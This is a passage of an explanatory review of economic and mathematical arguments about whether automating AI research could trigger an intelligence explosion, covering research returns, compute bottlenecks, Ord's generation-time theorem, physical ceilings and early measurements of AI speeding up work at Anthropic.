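In the Jones model, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there are already, so with enough of them research could go as fast as you like. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

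He therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise the limit. A good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at the same time, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. What happens when r is above 1 then depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the Jones model.
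- If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and results immediately and need no training when they join. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

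If Trammell is right, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 doesn't establish one, because the outcome also depends on how far the work can be divided, which hardly anyone has studied. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

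### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects friction to make the self-improvement loop much weaker. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is changing how researchers work and will soon run many experiments by itself, but he doubts that each round of improvement will make the next one larger.

One of Lambert's reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best human researchers balance many aims and make many ideas work together. He says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software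 that would design neural networks automatically, but that software never changed how he did his job.

He also expects each additional agent to help less. A researcher with three or four AI agents gets much more done. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same trouble managing other agents, because the agents are so similar to one another. This is close to Trammell's argument, and in the Jones model it would mean that λ is low, or falls as the number of researchers rises. Lambert's remaining reason, which he considers a smaller obstacle, is that people will still decide which projects get the computing power.

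Lambert knows from experience how models are made, and the frictions he describes are real. But he doesn't estimate their size, and progress can accelerate despite them if the loop is strong enough. In the case above with r at 1.2, λ is 0.6, which already assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about half.

Lambert forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. If he meant algorithmic efficiency, this would be very pessimistic. Linear growth in efficiency with AI doing the research requires β to equal 1 + λ, so with λ no higher than 1, r could be at most 0.5. Every central estimate in the table is higher. The forecast would be less pessimistic if he meant progress on a capability scale such as Epoch AI's index. Cunningham and colleagues note that the index has risen by roughly the same number of points each time training compute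 has multiplied by a given factor. If gains in efficiency have the same effect, steady exponential growth in efficiency would appear on the index as a straight line, and Lambert could be right even if r were as high as 1.

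## Whether computing power, data or people would hold progress back

The usual estimates of r, the returns to research, include only researchers' labour as an input. But research also requires computing power to test ideas, data to train models and, for now, people to decide what is worth trying. If AI supplied almost unlimited labour while one of these stayed scarce, the scarce input might limit the speed of progress.

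### Substitutes and complements

A café can make sandwiches with butter or margarine. If butter runs short, it can buy more margarine, so the two are substitutes. Bread and cheese are complements, because twenty slices of bread make only ten sandwiches, however much cheese the café has.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between these extremes. Economists describe the whole range with one formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

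Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, including AI labour. All three start at 1. α (alpha) is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how well one input can make up for a lack of the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes when ρ = 1 and complements when ρ is below zero, in which case a fixed amount of either limits how high Y can go.

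Suppose compute and labour each have a weight of one half, compute stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the sum in brackets shrinks towards 0.5. Raising 0.5 to the power of 1/(−0.2), or −5, gives 32. Research could therefore become at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers were added. The table shows the pace for other values of ρ.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
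|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

The value of ρ hardly matters if labour increases tenfold, but if labour increases a millionfold, it determines whether research becomes twice as fast or a thousand times as fast.

The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight given to compute. Forethought considers α less important and sets it to one half throughout. With ρ at −0.2, raising α to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to under 8, while reducing α to one third raises the ceiling to 243.

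At 32 times the present pace, a year of progress would take eleven days. That pace wouldn't last, because once extra labour no longer helps, research effort is effectively fixed. Percentage growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it does with a fixed staff of human researchers.

### Are factories a good guide?

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that the maximum speed-up is between 2 and 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, unlimited AI labour would speed it up less than sixfold.

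Forethought gives several reasons why AI research may be different. In studies of ρ, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of employing more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

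The effect of adding workers also depends on how much time there is to adjust. A factory that doubles its staff tomorrow has no room for them, but over ten years it can redesign the work to suit the larger workforce. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to zero, and Charles Jones, whose growth model is the source of r, suggested in 2003 that this kind of redesign was the reason. Davidson thinks fast AI workers might redesign the work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they first have to run experiments to find out which redesign works.

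Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. They would need only one route to better AI that didn't use much compute. This is an informed intuition, and he says a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0.

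### Four companies, two answers

For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If compute and labour are substitutes, companies should have moved their spending towards compute. If they are complements, companies should have spent a larger share on people, because cheap compute is little use without them. The size of the shift gives the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

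| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimate of σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | strong substitutes, no ceiling |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10 | almost perfect complements |

Companies spent a growing share on compute, which makes compute look like a substitute for labour. The second version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same spending looks like companies paying more for something they can't do without. The estimated σ is negative, which is impossible in theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

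Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs 10 per cent. Getting the ratio wrong by the same proportion every year would not affect σ, but missing a change in the ratio over time would.

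The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap the pace of progress at about 325 times the present one.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the 2025 findings inconclusive because the data are poor and nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. They propose that AI companies randomly vary the amounts of labour and compute they give research teams. Using AI agents in place of people would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

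Forethought replies to the pessimistic version that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run twice as many experiments each time efficiency doubled, provided it didn't keep making its models larger. Davidson adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments possible near that size has fallen over the past ten years. Progress has not slowed, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

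Even if the need for compute puts no ceiling on progress, it can weaken the feedback loop. When σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is that r times labour's weight exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that is labour's weight, allowing for compute reduces the effective return to research from between 1.2 and 1.9, the recent central estimates of r, to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress on fixed hardware would then gradually slow down.

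### Gains that need larger models or better data

Davidson's point about the past ten years assumes that the progress came from researchers' ideas. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that much of it may have come from larger training runs. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should have been about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this puzzling because the two models have fairly similar designs.

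An experiment that Ho discusses partly explains this. Researchers compared a modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient. At 3 × 10¹⁶ it was 26 times as efficient, and extending the trend to 10²³ gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data.

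The benefit of an invention grows as companies train larger models, so one invention can look like years of steady discovery. Estimates of r attribute all of that growth to researchers. Scale also matters when researchers test ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small tests and fail in large ones, so relying on small tests is risky.

However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, so extrapolating to 10²³ covers five orders of magnitude, and the trend could change over that range. Scale also doesn't explain why models improved over the year before Ho wrote, when training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily.

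Companies have moved from training models on raw web pages to using filtered text, specially written examples and text generated by other models. The gains can be large. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and this kind of imitation is better for reproducing existing abilities with less compute than for creating new ones.

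Ho's findings could raise or lower estimates of r. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than threefold as many estimates assume, r roughly doubles for the same research effort. If much of the rise came from scaling up, r falls. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but did not rule it out. He gives about a 15 per cent chance of software efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year. That is within Forethought's range of 10 to 40 per cent for a rise of that size without more hardware, although their arguments suggest a wider disagreement.

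Ho doubts that many large improvements are available at a fixed scale, since researchers would probably have found them already. This argument is weaker if AI can search far more thoroughly than people have. He would like researchers to repeat the transformer comparison with much larger models, test how much progress people make when their compute is restricted, and measure the gains from training after pretraining, which most existing estimates largely omit.

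### Data and human judgement

If better data has driven much of the progress, further progress may depend on whether AI can keep producing it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text for pretraining gives a one-time boost. Reinforcement learning looks more promising, because companies can keep building new tasks for models to practise on, and AI could help to design them. But some data has to come from the outside world. For example, AI can't work out from existing text whether a new drug is safe over five years, so someone has to run a trial for that long.

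Cunningham and colleagues also mention a reason for optimism, a 2024 study that found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Ho, who co-wrote the study, now calls this result weak evidence because small changes to the statistical method could reverse it.

Human judgement could also be scarce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI researchers call the ability to choose well "taste". If AI lacks it, adding more agents could produce more results than the people in charge have time to assess.

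How tight this bottleneck is also depends on ρ. Suppose the part of research that only people can do has a weight of one tenth. Unlimited AI labour on everything else could make research 10 times as fast if ρ is −1, and 100,000 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. The larger speed-up would require trial and error to be quite a good substitute for judgement. But trial and error takes many experiments, so a shortage of judgement would worsen a shortage of compute.

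AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a model's training. If two processes each account for half the cost of a training run, making one free would only halve the total cost, and progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other. Some parts have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, a perfect version would be only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

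### Revenue buys more compute

The arguments so far assume a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so a ceiling of 32 times today's pace would rise to about 106 times today's pace after a year.

AI can help pay for this growth. A better model earns more revenue, which the company spends on chips that help make the next model better still. Davidson and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop.

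Several loops can together accelerate progress even when each is too weak to do so alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when AI revenue buys compute, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. In the following example, the numbers are invented, capability means algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1.

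| Loop | Effect of 1% more capability | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | research goes 0.6% faster | 0.6 |
| Revenue buys training compute | revenue rises 0.3%, and capability rises in step with training compute | 0.3 |
| Revenue buys research compute | revenue rises 0.3%, and each 1% more research compute makes research 0.4% faster | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.02 |

With software alone, progress would keep slowing, but adding the revenue loops takes it just over the threshold for an explosion. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but not one in which companies keep adding chips.

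Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than calculation, that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for making more chips, and higher still when all three operate. The 50 per cent for software is consistent with Forethought's 10 to 40 per cent for a 100,000-fold rise in a year, because progress can accelerate without going nearly that far.

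The economic loops are slower than the software loop, since new code can run within minutes while new data centres take much longer to build. They also depend on people outside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, provide most of the money the companies spend, and that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If spending on AI keeps growing faster than the economy, it will eventually reach the limit of what the economy can pay for, unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

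### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine whether AI could do that. They assume that output depends on many tasks that complement one another. Even if every other task were in infinite supply, output could not exceed the amount of the scarcest one. If software accounts for 2 per cent of the economy and ρ is −1, infinite software would make the economy only about 2 per cent larger.

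Jones and Tonetti's history of American business since 1950 shows why automation still matters so much. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains only afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They estimate that, if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving the machines on tasks already automated would have added little, because the tasks still done by people would have held output back.

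They then project the model forwards. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income reaches a mathematical singularity around 2060, when it becomes infinite. Growth rises in both cases, but it explodes only when machines take over the last human tasks. The figures are preliminary. To produce them, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call heroic.

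Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as a serious limit on growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow and, partly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent.

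The speed of automation also explains much of the difference between Jones and Tonetti's results and those of Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation reached a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks, but find that these don't prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base their speeds on the past, when engineers had to design a machine or program for each kind of work. If one AI system can learn many kinds of work at once, past speeds will understate how fast the weak links disappear. They could disappear from AI research well before the rest of the economy, because nearly all AI research takes place on computers.

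## How fast growth could become and where it would stop

If AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up, growth could stay exponential at a higher percentage rate, or the rate itself could keep rising. In double-exponential growth, the pattern Kurzweil saw in computing, the rate grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises in proportion to the quantity that is growing, or to a power of it, so the quantity would reach infinity on a fixed date.

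In the table, all three start at 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Years | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 20 | 194 million | – |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the formulas behind these columns and was surprised by how easily a singularity appeared. The hyperbolic column comes from a yearly gain proportional to x². If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 2, x still goes to infinity, but it takes 100 years, and at 1.01 it takes 1,000 years. Double-exponential growth comes from a gain proportional to x(1 + log x), which grows only slightly faster than x. If the part in brackets is squared, x again goes to infinity in a finite time.

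### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In the simplest model of growth to infinity, which comes from Chalmers, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The first n doublings take 4 − 4/2ⁿ years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold speed-up, are complete about a day and a half before the four years end. After twenty, two minutes remain, and the computers must design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips in one minute.

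Writers usually trace this argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but his own version was slower and included money. He let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1, and

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

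Spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of the original size would double x every four years, so a community twice as large would double it in two. For any positive R, c goes to infinity. It does so in about four and a half years if a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price.

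Solomonoff did not expect infinity, but he did predict a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

The doubtful assumption is that computing keeps getting cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers, since the chip industry has needed many times more research to keep the same pace. Moravec had a similar doubt about his own earlier equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, then called this "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He still got a singularity under several weaker assumptions, but got ordinary exponential growth when he made speed proportional to knowledge.

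So far, faster computers have not sped up chip design in proportion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines Intel's engineers having to work on ten-year-old computers, and thinks it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to slow to its pace of ten years earlier. But people did most of the thinking at Intel. Solomonoff's artificial researchers run on the chips they improve, so we can infer little about them from Intel.

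### Ord's theorem

Ord objects that the equations in these models are continuous, so every improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. Real improvements come in rounds, because someone has to finish a better chip or model before it can help make its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Let Tₙ be the time the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is:

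A goes to infinity at a finite time if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Ord names the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. The proof is short:

1. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date.
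2. If the gains don't add up without limit, A never passes every level, however many rounds there are.
3. If both conditions hold, choose any level you like. A finite number of rounds is enough to pass it, and those rounds all finish before the total time is up. Since this is true of every level, A goes to infinity by then.

Two of Ord's examples show that even huge gains can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth round is slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains grow without limit,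 so there is a singularity.

The process without a singularity would seem far more dramatic to anyone living through both. After a century, the process with a singularity has gained only about 516 points, and it goes to infinity seven months later. Whether a process has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much it would matter to people.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

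In the Jones model, which most recent work on self-improvement uses, the gain is proportional to a power of A. Any growth faster than exponential then reaches infinity in a finite time, so double-exponential growth doesn't occur. This changes if the gains come in rounds of fixed length. Suppose A starts at 1 and gains A² a year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gain arrives once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The percentage gain keeps rising and the growth is roughly double-exponential, but A is finite in every year.

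The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even a second. A process needs only rising percentage gains to grow faster than exponentially, but to reach infinity its rounds must also shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks this is very unlikely for any physical process, so he treats faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a matching result by a different method. They use recent central estimates for AI research, with r at about 1.4 and software initially growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. In continuous time, their equation goes to infinity after about 17 months. Adding any fixed delay, however short, between improving the software and using it for research removes the infinity but leaves double-exponential growth. They stress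 that the dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

Rising growth rates are therefore not evidence that a singularity is coming. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. Doubling times can also mislead. Even if every round of improvement takes a year, they fall towards zero if the gains grow quickly enough. Ord suggests that policymakers require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

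### How short can a round be?

Ord's examples of loops range from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools it works with in seconds. Better pretraining takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, would take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also advance.

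Burtsev (2026) calculates in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a long cycle limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a cycle takes six months and, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, each gain in research ability leads to one twice as large in the next cycle. The effect of an improvement can then double at most every six months. Extra researchers or chips bring the process closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle raises it.

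The obvious delay for software is retraining. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, put a leading model's training run at about three months. A company can shorten the next run by using some of its efficiency gains to train an equally good model faster, rather than a better one in the same time. Davidson roughly guesses that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, or six times with retraining, because one doubling goes into halving the training time. Cutting a run from 100 days to one would take nearly seven doublings, and would work only if the company could divide the training among enough chips.

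The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. Davidson's simple model gives these times, in months, from full automation to infinity. The last row also assumes a faster start.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

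Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when the explosion begins. By Ord's theorem, growth could not become infinite if training runs had any minimum length, so the table is more useful for comparing delays than for predicting an end. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, tools and ways of running a model, could make progress faster than the table suggests.

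Developers must test each new model as well as train it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, lists rising validation costs as one factor that could slow growth. It also points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

If generation time has a minimum, Ord finds it plausible that progress would begin as exponential growth at the speed of human research. The growth rate would then climb as AI took over and rounds got shorter. Once rounds could shrink no further, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, and it would eventually level off. If each round brings a gain of 10 per cent, for example, cutting the round from a year to a month would raise growth from 10 per cent a year to 214 per cent.

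### Ceilings

Sandberg (2018) found that present computers are far from the physical limits on processing speed. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and chips use many times that for each operation.

Communication is different, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. Light would take about 0.13 seconds to go round the Earth. To a mind thinking a million times as fast as a person, that would feel like a day and a half, so a worldwide system of such minds would spend much of its time waiting for messages.

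Rapid growth would use up even an enormous supply of energy quite soon. The Sun gives out roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass the Sun's output in about 44 years. The galaxy has some 200 billion other stars, but reaching them would be slow. Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system could be at most cubic, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume within reach grows with the cube of time.

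Progress could easily stop much earlier. Ord lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data as separate ceilings, each perhaps far below what physics allows. An explosion that ended at one of these lower ceilings could produce a system that was far more intelligent than any person but still made mistakes, needed experiments and failed to predict chaotic systems such as the weather. People who discuss an explosion sometimes assume instead that it would end in perfect rationality.

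### How many years in one?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much progress might happen before software reaches its ceiling. They imagine that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. A simulation then runs many times with different values for three main parameters:

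| Parameter | Range | Middle value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | small surveys of AI researchers and a simple growth model |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | image recognition data, adjusted five times |
| Possible efficiency gains before the ceiling | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | 10¹¹ times | comparison with human learning |

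One model gives about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at its recent rate, would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. For four months instead of a year, the chances are about 40 and 10 per cent. Fitting thirty years of progress into one would require efficiency to rise by a factor of about 10³⁰ or, more plausibly, an entirely new kind of AI. A version of the model that included retraining gave almost the same results, though it assumed that training runs would keep getting shorter as progress sped up.

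Much of this is judgement, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. One of the surveys behind the initial speed-up had five respondents, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. The ceiling is even less certain. They assume that the first fully automated researcher takes 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn over a lifetime, then add guesses about how far AI could surpass human learning. Better data, for instance, might add a factor of 3 to 300. They lowered the top of the resulting range because it seemed too high.

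The headline figures depend more on the initial speed-up than the word "explosion" suggests. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so with computing power fixed, three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. In the distribution they chose, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding six. Ten years of progress in one requires a factor of 20, and the chance of starting above that is 17 per cent. Both chances are close to the final results, so the one-year figures would be much the same if progress jumped to a new speed and stayed there. The feedback loop makes more difference over four months. Three years of progress in that time requires a factor of 18. Only about a fifth of the initial speed-ups are that large, but in the simulation the chance of making that much progress in four months is 40 per cent.

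Even the modest outcomes would be large. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, came three years after GPT-2, and o3 came three years after that. Ord points out that self-improvement could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. To illustrate what a hundredfold larger scientific community might mean, Solomonoff listed relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, lasers and computers, all from the previous hundred years. He asked his readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year, when any one of them might take a person years to understand.

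## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building better ones, so researchers can measure part of the self-improvement loop instead of only modelling it. The measurements bear mainly on Chalmers's amplification premise, that a better AI researcher will keep producing further improvements. They can show whether and by how much AI is speeding up AI research, and whether the speed-up grows as models improve, but not yet how far the process would go. They also cover very little outside AI research and programming.

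### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the most detailed public account from inside an AI company. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

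Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that AI doesn't write longer programs for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that the company would do just as well without any AI if every employee worked four times as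 fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Its author considered this very unlikely.

There are good reasons to distrust such polls. Anthropic had used an earlier survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that survey and found too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and a problem with how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had already shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

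Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a very large improvement in eleven months on a task that AI researchers do in their own work, but a 52-fold gain on one small program doesn't mean that research as a whole goes 52 times faster.

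Judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, although the Claude doing the marking may share the blind spots of the models it marks.

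### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

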